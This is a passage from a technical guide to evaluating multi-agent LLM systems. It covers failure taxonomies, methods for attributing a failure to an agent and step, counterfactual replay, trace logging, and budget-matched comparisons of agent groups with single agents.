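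Errors harvested from failed runs have already escaped the system's checks once, so they are probably harder to catch than the average error, and the measured detection rate will be too low for errors in general. The evaluator can get a more representative set of errors by checking a random sample of sub-agents' reports, including those from successful runs, against their sources. The evaluator also has to harvest again after a change of base model or prompt, because the system may stop making some of the old errors and start making others.

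## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means tracing a bad result back to the agent and step that caused it. An evaluator who plants a fault knows where it began, but an ordinary failure leaves only a bad result and a trace that may run to more than a hundred steps. Agents often fail without any error message, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. Knowing what kinds of failure the system tends to have helps before attempting attribution on single runs.

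### Sorting failures by kind

The best-known classification is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Mert Cemri and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They built it from the traces upward, reading more than 200 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks and grouping what had gone wrong into 14 failure modes:

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's instructions, disobeying the role's instructions, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not recognising when to stop |
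| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or not at all, checking incorrectly |

Three people independently labelled 15 traces and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. A language model can then apply the labels to many more traces. The collection has since grown to more than 1,600 traces.

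The categories affect which agent is blamed. For the vague semiconductor brief, the closest mode is probably the failure to ask for clarification, which places the fault with the sub-agents that received the brief instead of the orchestrator that wrote it.

The reported shares of failures also need careful interpretation because they describe particular frameworks on particular tasks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the three groups made up 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% of failures, but a later version of MAST puts misalignment between agents at 32.3%. *Maat* (2026) omits the frequencies of individual failure modes because they changed between revisions.

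*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) draws conclusions that MAST can't support. It states that multi-agent systems fail in production at rates between 41% and 87%, but those rates come from benchmark tasks. It also attributes 79% of failures to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the base model. That figure matches the sum of MAST's first two groups, but the labels can't rule out the base model as a cause, because an agent that disobeyed its instructions might have obeyed them with a better base model.

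A failure mode can also be present without causing the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents' traces, including those from successful runs. With GPT-OSS-120B, incorrect verification occurred in 94% of failed runs but also in 50% of successful ones. With Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%. Incorrect verification is therefore associated with failure, but how strongly depends on the model.

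Some MAST failure modes may not apply to a given system, because MAST comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps don't arise in the same way when each agent holds its own context. Jarmak recommends deriving the categories from one's own traces, and cites a procedure in which the evaluator reads at least 100 traces, notes the first thing that went wrong in each, groups the notes into five to ten themes and starts with the most frequent.

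*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) presents a taxonomy of failures in debates between agents. The researchers ran teams of open-weight models on 7,300 tasks, including medical and financial questions and programming. They built the taxonomy from 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. A language model summarised each failure and proposed labels, which the researchers merged into six groups: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. A debate can have several labels.

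Three people described the errors in 200 failed debates before seeing the taxonomy, to test whether its categories covered enough. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the taxonomy's detailed labels. Pitre and colleagues then compared failed debates with 500 successful ones and found that 91.2% of the successful debates contained at least one error.

| Kind of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
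|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, so the failed debates differed mainly in that the agents didn't correct their errors. This is partly true by definition, because a debate that ends on a wrong answer has not recovered. Pitre and colleagues hid the outcome from the model that labelled the errors, but the model could still guess it if it could detect that the answer was wrong.

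The comparison still suggests that retrieval is a more promising remedy than adding agents. On two question sets, letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference.

### The decisive error

An evaluator who knows the kind of failure still needs a definition of cause to find the step responsible. Most later work uses the definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Under this definition, a mistaken action in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would have made the run succeed. Every earlier step stays the same, and the later steps can change in response to the correction.

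In symbols, let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after correcting agent $i$'s action at step $t$. The action is a decisive error if

$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z\bigl(\tau^{(i,t)}\bigr)=0.$$

If several actions qualify, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the earliest. Agent-level accuracy is the share of failures for which a method correctly identifies the responsible agent, and step-level accuracy is the share for which it correctly identifies the exact step.

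Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that once a step is corrected, the later actions adjust and are correct too. Suppose a sub-agent misreads a source at step 5 and the orchestrator makes an unrelated mistake at step 12, either of which is enough to make the run fail. Correcting step 5 would make the run succeed only if the orchestrator also got step 12 right, but a real system might well repeat that mistake.

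Another reasonable definition, used in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), attributes a failure to the step at which it became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier whose job is to catch such errors lets it through, the verifier is at fault, because the run could still have recovered until then. Two benchmarks can therefore identify different steps as the cause of failure in the same trace.

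### Reading the trace

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in the Who&When dataset. The tasks came from GAIA and from AssistantBench, a test of time-consuming web tasks. All but one of the systems were small teams that an algorithm had put together, each for a single task. The exception was Magentic-One, a hand-built system with an orchestrator and specialists for jobs such as browsing the web.

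Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the decisive errors, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. They sometimes had to visit the websites in a sub-agent's browsing history to check whether it had missed information.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could do the same work in three ways. It read the whole trace and named the agent and step, or it went through the trace one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or it repeatedly chose the half of the trace that contained the error. These are the results when GPT-4o did not know the right answer to the task:

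| Method | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole trace | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the generated teams, all three methods were worse than guessing at finding the step that caused the failure. Giving the stepwise method the task's correct answer raised its accuracy to 25.5%. The agent-level results are also less impressive than they look, because the teams were small enough to make the right agent easier to guess. Of the 121 generated cases that *POIROT* (2026) uses, 89 had teams of three agents.

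Reading the whole trace was best for finding the agent, probably because it lets the model compare what the agents did. It also used the fewest tokens, about 17,000 per failure on Magentic-One, compared with 88,000 for the stepwise method. A combined method, which chose the agent from the whole trace and then searched only that agent's steps, found the right step in 12.3% of cases but used 149,000 tokens. On the longest traces, of 93 to 130 steps, the three basic methods found almost no decisive steps.

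An evaluator who has repeated runs of the same task can compare them instead of relying on a single trace. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) does this with spectrum analysis, a technique from software testing that treats a line of code as suspicious if it runs more often in failing tests than in passing ones. The paper applies the same reasoning to agents' actions. The comparison is statistical, so an action can look suspicious merely because it tends to follow the real mistake.

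### Fuller traces and experts who disagree

Attribution was difficult partly because the Who&When traces include what each agent wrote but not what it had read. Chen and colleagues judge that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the cases. When an agent returns the wrong year, for example, the trace may not show whether the agent misread its brief or the brief asked for the wrong year.

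The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failures with full traces, from Magentic-One, a generator of agent teams, and SWE-Agent, a single agent for programming tasks. With the full traces, a model that could move around the trace and look things up found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%, compared with 54% and 17% when it had only the agents' outputs. Removing the inputs reduced step-level accuracy more than removing the description of the system did.

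TraceElephant also lets a method re-run the system from a suspected step. Re-running raised average step-level accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, but this amounts to only six more correct steps across 220 failures, two in each of the three systems. The benchmark probably understates the benefit of re-running, because its answer key lists only the step that experts agreed on for each failure. A method scores zero if it finds a different step whose correction would also have prevented the failure.

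Experts often disagree about which step is at fault, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats that disagreement as useful information. Three experts each reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explaining why and describing what the agent should have done. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect the system to search the web first and fault it for writing code, while another accepts the code and faults a later step.

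In and colleagues rank the steps by how many of three experts marked them, so that a developer can start with the steps all three marked. They find that language models sampled several times recover much of the range of expert opinion, and conclude that earlier benchmarks made the models look worse than they are. This is partly right, since scoring against a single accepted answer counts some defensible answers as wrong. But checking several guesses against several accepted answers also produces more matches, so the improvement doesn't show that a single diagnosis has become trustworthy.

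### Dependencies and handoffs

A dependency graph connects each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. This narrows the search for the faulty step but doesn't identify it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error went into the final answer. A graph would connect the final answer to that agent's step, and that step to the program, without showing which one introduced the error.

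BLADE therefore audits the handoffs. A model first estimates which earlier steps each step depends on. For at most two of these sources per step, it then judges whether the receiving agent used the source faithfully, introduced an error, passed on an existing one, or repaired one. The model then reads the whole trace with these findings and chooses the decisive step, which may be one the audit did not flag.

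Guo and colleagues tested this on 1,228 failures from Who&When and its successor, Who&When Pro. The successor is much larger, with 12,326 failures in the full collection, and its labels come from an experiment instead of expert reading. According to *ReCast* (2026), the builders of Who&When Pro inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed.

The table shows step-level accuracy without the right answer to the task. The 2025 column repeats GPT-4o's results, and the other columns use a newer model called Jev:

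| Failures | Whole trace, 2025 | Whole trace, 2026 | With dependencies | With dependencies and audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 3.5% | 24.1% | 27.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, generated teams | 13.5% | 50.0% | 51.6% | 54.0% |
| Pro, Magentic-One | – | 78.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| Pro, DyLAN (debating agents) | – | 52.6% | 53.9% | 56.6% |

Most of the progress on the original dataset came from the newer model and the prompting, since results from reading the whole trace improved by 21 and 36 points. Dependencies alone helped little and made results slightly worse in one case. The audit added 2 to 3 points on each set. On the 58 natural Magentic-One failures, BLADE's lead over reading the whole trace is only four cases, and repeated halving did equally well. BLADE's average lead across all five sets is better supported, at 5.6 points (95% interval 2.8 to 8.6).

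Inserted errors were much easier to find than natural ones. The same method, applied to the same type of system, was 78.7% accurate for inserted errors and 24.1% accurate for natural ones. Shorter traces explain part of the gap, but accuracy was still 52.6% for inserted errors in runs with more than seven agent steps. Audit findings were also weaker evidence in natural failures. An agent's decision that the audit flagged as introducing an error was the decisive step in 59.5% of cases on Pro's Magentic-One runs, but in only 11.9% on the natural failures in Who&When. Developers should expect results on their own systems to be closer to those for natural failures.

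In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs from Pro, inserting the error also left a mismatch between the trace and a log of the orchestrator's instructions at exactly the step with the error. Guo and colleagues removed this log before testing. A method with access to it could have scored well by comparing it with the trace, without analyzing the failure.

Jarmak cites Ma and colleagues (2025), whose causal-inference method found the decisive step in 36.2% of cases, but still advises keeping people involved in attribution. At current accuracy on natural failures, a model's answer is useful for deciding where to start reading the log, but it isn't reliable enough to justify rewriting an agent's instructions.

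### Replaying a run from a corrected step

The definition of a decisive error describes an experiment that the evaluator can often run. The evaluator restores the run to the moment before a suspected mistake, corrects that one action and lets the system continue, which is the reverse of fault injection. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that this experiment is necessary. *DoVer* (2025) automates it by making a small change, re-running the system and scoring how much closer it gets to the goal. It also names tools for doing this by hand, such as LangGraph, which saves checkpoints and can branch from them.

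Because runs vary by chance, one successful replay proves little. A better measure of the effect of correcting step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = P(\text{success}\mid \text{step } t \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success}\mid \text{step } t \text{ unchanged}).$$

Suppose a user asks for a chip maker's current production capacity. At step 3, the orchestrator writes a brief that doesn't mention a year. At step 9, a sub-agent returns a figure that is three years out of date. At step 14, a verifier passes it, and the report is wrong. The evaluator replays the run 20 times unchanged and 20 times with each step corrected:

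| What the evaluator corrects | Successes in 20 replays | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | – |
| The vague brief | 16 | 60 points |
| The outdated figure | 18 | 70 points |
| The verifier's decision | 15 | 55 points |

Each correction should be compared with unchanged replays from the same point, because restarting at step 14 keeps the outdated figure, while restarting at step 3 gives the system another chance to avoid it. In this hypothetical example, unchanged replays succeed 4 times in 20 from each of the three points.

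All three steps qualify as causes. If a correction had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 4 and 15 successes would arise about once in 800 experiments. But the gap between 15 and 18 would arise about 41% of the time if the two corrections worked equally well. Twenty replays are enough to show that each step mattered, but not to rank the steps.

The benchmarks' rules don't settle the matter either. Zhang and colleagues would blame the brief, as the earliest decisive error, while Chen and colleagues would blame the verifier, as the last agent whose job was to prevent the failure. An evaluator who picked the largest effect would blame the sub-agent. We also can't split the blame into shares, because the gains from the three corrections add up to 185 points when only 80 were available. The gains overlap because any one correction makes the other two largely unnecessary.

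The choice of repair then depends on the resources it needs and how many other runs it would help. A rule that every brief must state the year takes one line in the orchestrator's prompt. If the orchestrator follows it 90% of the time, about $0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 74\%$ of runs like this one should succeed. A date check by the verifier uses extra tokens in every run, and if it catches half of the outdated figures, the success rate rises only to about 48%. But it would also catch outdated figures that a sub-agent returns in answer to a good brief, so a system that handles many dated facts may need it anyway.

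These are predictions from one run, and the evaluator corrected only one brief by hand. A new rule in the prompt may change other briefs in unexpected ways, so the evaluator still has to run the repaired system on the full set of tasks.

A correction can invalidate the experiment if it contains more than the agent could have known. A corrected brief may add the missing year, but if it also names the page with the right figure, the replay may succeed because the agent was given the answer, even if the missing year didn't cause the failure. Websites can change between the original run and the replay, so the scaffolding should reuse recorded tool results wherever the agent makes the same call.

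Sometimes correcting a single step doesn't help, because the run contains two independent errors and either is enough to make it fail. Every $\Delta_t$ is then close to zero, even though the errors are easy to see. The evaluator has to correct steps in pairs, and the number of replays grows quickly. Five suspected steps make ten pairs, which require 200 replays at 20 per pair. It makes sense to have a model or a person propose a few candidates first and use replay only to test them.

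### Blaming one copy among many

Every agent in Who&When's generated teams ran on GPT-4o, so the agent that the experts named as responsible for a failure had the same weights as the others. The experts identified where the failure happened. Its cause could have been the agent's brief, context, tools, or position in the workflow, or a weakness that all the copies shared.

Replay can separate these explanations if the evaluator changes one thing at a time at the faulty step:

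| What the evaluator changes | Likely fault if the error mostly disappears |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but samples the step again | Chance |
| The wording of the brief | The brief |
| The messages and documents the agent can see | The context |
| The tool or the source behind it | The tool |
| Which agent does this part, or when | The position |
| The base model | A weakness of the base model |

Suppose the same model makes the same mistake in 17 of 20 new samples, and another model makes it in 3 of 20 with the same input. Retries or a vote among copies of the first model would then help little. The other model's lower error rate suggests that the base model is the source of the mistake. But a clearer brief might also have prevented it, in which case the evaluator can fix it without changing the model. Dividing the credit for a whole score between model and scaffolding is a larger problem that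 needs its own experiments.

Evaluators should record both the agent that failed and the kind of failure, because counting failures only by agent can obscure a weakness that all the copies share. For example, if every copy trusts unreliable websites, the market researcher may cause the failure in one run, the fact-checker in another and the orchestrator in a third. These look like three unrelated failures when counted by agent, even though they have the same cause and need only one repair.

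Pitre and colleagues found that teams built from one model had more recovery failures but fewer communication failures than mixed teams. They suggest that copies coordinate easily but share blind spots, so wrong assumptions go unchallenged. This pattern fits the correlated errors measured earlier, but it is only indirect evidence of what causes them.

Totals over many failures are a more trustworthy guide to which role to work on than single diagnoses. On Magentic-One, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible, as the experts did, although the methods were poor at finding the step in any one run. But an agent that does more of the work has more chances to fail. If one agent causes 30 failures in 600 steps and another causes 10 in 50, the second fails four times as often per step despite causing fewer failures in total.

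### What the trace has to record

Finding the agent and step that caused a failure depends on what the scaffolding saved during the run. For every step, TraceElephant records which agent acted, its complete input, its output, and each tool call with its arguments, result and status. It also records the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

The complete input means the text that reached the model. If the scaffolding cut off the end of a long report, the trace should contain the shortened version. Otherwise, the evaluator may blame an agent for failing to act on a warning that was cut from its input.

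In a system of copies, the trace should also record the exact model version behind every agent, a unique identifier for each sub-agent, and a link to the brief that started it. Otherwise, ten copies with the same name and weights are impossible to tell apart.

The order of events is harder to establish when agents work in parallel. Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step, so there is always an earliest error. When five sub-agents search at once, the one whose mistake has the earliest timestamp may not have influenced the others. The trace therefore has to record which messages each agent had received before it acted.

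Replay also requires saving the agents' memories, shared files and databases, along with the sampling settings and tool results. Saving all of this at every step of a long run would take a lot of storage. Checkpoints just before each brief, each returned report and each verification would instead cover the handoffs where an evaluator is most likely to want to make a correction.

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that a diagnosis rarely leads to changes in how a system is organised. Such changes are easier to make if developers keep the failed run's checkpoint and correction as a permanent test, because they can then check whether a later change to the prompts or the model brings the old failure back.

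## Comparing the system with a single agent on the same budget

Some failures, such as a vague brief, occur only when one agent delegates to another. An evaluator should therefore check whether delegation helps at all by giving the same tasks to a single agent with the same base model, tools and total budget as the system. The budgets need to match because a group of agents usually does more work than one agent, and extra work often improves a result no matter how many agents do it.

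### What to hold equal

A budget can limit tokens, model calls, money or elapsed time, and the choice can change which design looks better. Suppose a research job has five parts that each take ten searches, and every search returns 2,000 tokens. At every call, a model processes its entire context again, so an agent that does all 50 searches processes the early results dozens of times. Five sub-agents with separate contexts avoid most of this:

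| Measure | One agent | Five sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| New text read | 100,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Input tokens processed | 2.55 million | 0.55 million |
| Input cost if repeated text costs a tenth | As much as 345,000 new tokens | As much as 145,000 new tokens |
| Time at 10 seconds per search | 500 seconds | 100 seconds |

The example leaves out the orchestrator's work and everything the agents duplicate. In practice, groups of agents usually use more tokens. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* puts their use at 3 to 10 times that of a single agent for equivalent tasks, because the agents duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise results for each other.

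Money is probably the best measure for whoever pays for the system, but prices change, so the evaluator should record tokens as well. Time matters most when a user is waiting. Whichever measure the evaluator matches, the report should also give the others, and both the amounts each system was allowed and the amounts it used.

Another option is to let every design use as much compute as it needs and compare both quality and compute. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov did this with five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 that forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets. They fixed the model, the tools, the prompt template and the maximum length of each output, and measured total compute as a result. Two arrangements offered the best trade-offs between compute and accuracy, but no difference between any two arrangements remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This method also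 tests each design at only one level of compute. Running each design at several budgets would show whether the one that used less compute catches up in accuracy when it can use more.

Equal spending still doesn't guarantee equal information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a proof by Ao and colleagues (2026) that if two designs differ in their tools, retrieved text or transcript length, nobody can attribute a difference in their scores to structure alone. Five sub-agents may find more pages than a single agent with the same search tool. To test for this, the evaluator can give the single agent the documents the sub-agents found. If it then matches the group's score, the group's advantage came from finding information, and dividing the rest of the work added little.

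### Which single agent to compare with

The simplest baseline is one long run with the group's whole budget, but a single agent may stop early and leave most of that budget unspent. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) noticed this with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The visible reasoning from one call levelled off well below the requested budget, while several calls with the same total budget produced more. They therefore also tested a single agent instructed to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering. This mostly improved the Gemini models' accuracy but often didn't help the open models.

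A second baseline spends the budget on several independent runs and selects one answer. It shows whether the group beats plain repetition, but the result depends on the selection. Suppose a single agent always solves half the tasks and solves the other half 20% of the time, for an average of 60%. A group costs four times as much and succeeds on 75% of tasks. With four runs of the single agent, at least one is right on

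$$0.5 + 0.5\,(1-0.8^4) \approx 79.5\%$$

of tasks. If something could always recognise a right answer, repetition would beat the group. With a realistic selector, it may not. Assume the selector makes no mistakes on the easy half. On the harder tasks where at least one run is right, it has to choose a right answer about 85% of the time just to equal the group's 75%. The selector must also work without the answer key, since it won't have one in use, and its tokens count towards the budget.

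The third baseline gives one agent the sub-agents' instructions, one after another, in a single conversation. Unlike a long run, this keeps the group's division of the job and removes only the separate contexts. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* reports that a single agent used this way can reach the performance of same-model workflows, and does so more efficiently because it can reuse the stored calculations for text it has already processed. The paper's OneFlow algorithm, which designs workflows for one agent, lowered costs compared with existing tools for designing multi-agent workflows, without losing accuracy.

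If the group beats the long run but not the third baseline, the builder can keep the group's instructions and drop the extra agents. Each comparison needs several runs of the same tasks and should include pass^k, because a group can raise the average success rate without becoming more consistent.

### Anthropic's 90.2% gain

The best-known evidence for delegation lacks most of these controls. Anthropic reported that its Research system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This gain is presumably relative, so if the single agent scored 40%, the group would have scored 76%. Anthropic did not publish either score, the number of queries, or a margin of error.

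One example was a request to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group found the answers by dividing the companies among sub-agents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. This kind of request suits delegation because the search for one company's board doesn't depend on the search for another's.

The two systems differed in structure, models and probably token use. The mix of models is unlikely to explain the gain, since the sub-agents ran on the smaller Sonnet 4 and weaker sub-agents would normally lower a group's performance. Token use is a more serious problem for the comparison, because Anthropic's comparisons with chats imply that a group uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

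Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to their ability to use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. These figures describe a correlation, and they come from a different test than the 90.2% gain. They therefore don't show that tokens account for 80% of that gain, or what a single agent would have achieved with four times the tokens.

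The single agent might not have been able to use the extra tokens, since its context fills up and more tokens may then add little. In that case, both explanations are right, because the group does better by using more tokens, and it can use more because it has several contexts. Separating the two explanations would take at least two more systems: a single Opus 4 agent with the group's token budget, and a group that runs on Opus 4 throughout.

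Using a newer model is another alternative to delegation. Anthropic found that performance improved more from upgrading Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than from doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing a single agent and their four group arrangements with the same tools and task prompts. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main experiment, all the agents in a group ran on the same model. In the revised version of the study, they tested all five arrangements with nine models on each of four benchmarks and eight models on each of two others, for a total of 260 configurations.

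These are the average success rates of the single agents, with the relative change for the best and worst group arrangement:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Orchestrator, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Peers, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Peers, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
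| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Orchestrator, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

In percentage points, the largest gain is 28 (from 34.9% to 63.1%) and the largest loss is 40 (from 56.8% to 17.0%). The average change over all benchmarks and arrangements is −0.3%. Kim and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval from −58.7% to +77.2%, but this matches the spread of the individual results, which have a standard deviation of 37.5%, and can't describe the uncertainty of the average. The average is not very informative, because it depends on which benchmarks the study included. Without Finance Agent, it would be about −15%.

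The traces from the two extreme benchmarks show why the results differ. For a question about a merger, one sub-agent analysed regulation and news, another read the company's filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. None needed the others' findings to begin, and the orchestrator combined their findings at the end. A single agent did the same searches in sequence and covered less.

A single agent crafted a diorite wall in Minecraft in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite into the grid and crafted the wall. The orchestrated group spent its effort on messages, assigning one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent's job was necessary, because the lookup is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory.

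### Were the budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues say they matched their systems for reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, but other figures in the study contradict this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three sub-agents in an orchestrated group could each take 3 steps per round for up to 5 rounds, or 45 steps in all. On average, a single agent used 7.2 turns, an orchestrated group 27.7 and a hybrid group 44.3.

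The study also reports success per thousand tokens, which was 67.7 for single agents and 21.5 for orchestrated groups. Since both succeeded on about 46% of tasks, the groups must have used roughly three times as many tokens.

The difference in budget weakens the positive results more than the negative ones. The gain in financial analysis may come partly from extra turns, and a single agent with 28 turns might have narrowed the gap. The losses in crafting are harder to attribute to the budget, because the groups did worse while doing more. However, the limit of 3 steps per round may have interrupted some of their work.

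### The threshold near 45%

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The threshold comes from a regression that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. The estimated benefit of more agents shrinks as the single agent's success rate rises, and it reaches zero at

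$$P^* = \frac{0.040}{0.236} \approx 0.17$$

standard deviations above the average success rate, which they convert to about 45%. The numerator is the estimated effect of adding agents at an average success rate. Its 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could lie well to either side.

The evidence that the benefit shrinks is also weaker than the study claims. The term for this effect has a p-value of 0.004 if every configuration counts as an independent observation. When Kim and colleagues account for the similarity of results on the same benchmark, the p-value rises to 0.105. They still call the effect confirmed under this stricter test, but the p-value of 0.004 they cite is for a different term, which shows only that groups do better on tasks where single agents also do well.

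Relative gains inevitably shrink somewhat as the single agent's accuracy rises, because the group's accuracy can't exceed 100%. When a single agent scores 62.9%, a group can improve on that by at most 59%.

The revision added two benchmarks, and the published results list nine models on each (the text says eight), giving 18 comparisons. Where the single agent scored 45% or less, the best of the four groups beat it in 9 of 10 cases. Where it scored more, the best group beat it in only 1 of 8. The first result is weak evidence that groups help, because the highest of four noisy scores would usually beat a fifth even if all five arrangements were equally good. The second is stronger evidence against the groups, since they had four chances to beat the single agent and rarely did. But each score comes from only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and some of the high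 single-agent scores were probably lucky.

The benchmark averages fit the threshold only loosely. On Terminal-Bench, single agents averaged 34.4%, yet three of the four group arrangements did worse. On WorkBench, single agents averaged 62.9%, and peers did slightly better. The independence of a task's parts seems to be a better guide to whether a group will help than the single agent's score is. Single agents have almost the same success rate on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but adding an orchestrator helped greatly on Finance Agent and hurt on Terminal-Bench.

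### How well the formula predicts

The full regression has a cross-validated R-squared of 0.373, so it predicts about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The difference of 0.013 is much smaller than the standard deviation between rounds of cross-validation, which was 0.170. The full regression is also the worst of the study's four versions by the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra terms.

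One reason may be that Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement a single value for each coordination measure and used that value for every benchmark. With only five arrangements, a regression is unlikely to separate the effect of message traffic from that of duplicated work.

They report that the formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. They also tested it on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using only BrowseComp-Plus. It chose the hybrid arrangement for all three, but hybrid was never the best. Delegation still helped, with the best group beating the single agent by 6.7% with GPT-5.2 and by about 40% with each Gemini model. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that either the formula or the gains carry over.

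### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues report error amplification of 17.2-fold for independent agents and 4.4-fold for an orchestrator. These figures can't be ratios of error rates. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so a group that failed every time would have an error rate only 1.9 times as high.

The study contains two measures with similar names. Task-level amplification is the group's error rate divided by the single agent's:

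$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1-P_{\text{group}}}{1-P_{\text{single}}}.$$

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of a multi-agent system's failure rate to a single agent's at about 1.1 to 1.3. Based on the average success rates in their study, the ratio is 1.18 for independent agents, which succeeded 37.0% of the time compared with 46.6% for single agents. Groups with an orchestrator failed almost exactly as often as single agents on average, with a ratio of about 1.01.

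The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level estimates that Kim and colleagues derive from tokens, and they are meant to measure how much extra work results from coordination failures. They are hard to interpret in practice, because independent agents have the highest value although they never coordinate and the study classifies none of their errors as coordination failures. Independent agents also used only 58% more turns than single agents.

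Trace-level amplification didn't significantly predict success in the regression either (p = 0.658). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.022), which suggests that amplification does more harm on tasks that a single agent handles well. The interaction remained significant when Kim and colleagues accounted for the similarity of results within a benchmark, but not when they corrected for testing 19 terms at once.

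A third measure, the rate of factual errors, gives some reason to prefer a group that checks its work to one that merely joins the outputs together. Arrangements with an orchestrator or peer discussion had 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent agents had 4.6% more. But evaluators should not use 17.2 or 4.4 to calculate how often errors reach the final answer. To find that rate, they need to plant errors and count how many reach it.

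### When one agent does as well

Tran and Kiela matched the budget more strictly, and their results favour the single agent. They counted only thinking tokens (the text a model produces while reasoning), not prompts or final answers. The questions came from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks and required combining several facts. The single agent answered in one call. The five multi-agent designs included a chain of workers, parallel workers, a debate and a set of independent answers with a judge.

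Averaged over four models and both benchmarks, a single agent with 500 thinking tokens answered 39.0% of questions correctly, compared with 38.0% for debate and 37.6% for the chain. With only 100 tokens, debate scored 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela point out that a budget this small produces hardly any useful reasoning. At every larger budget, they found that the single agent was best or statistically tied for best.

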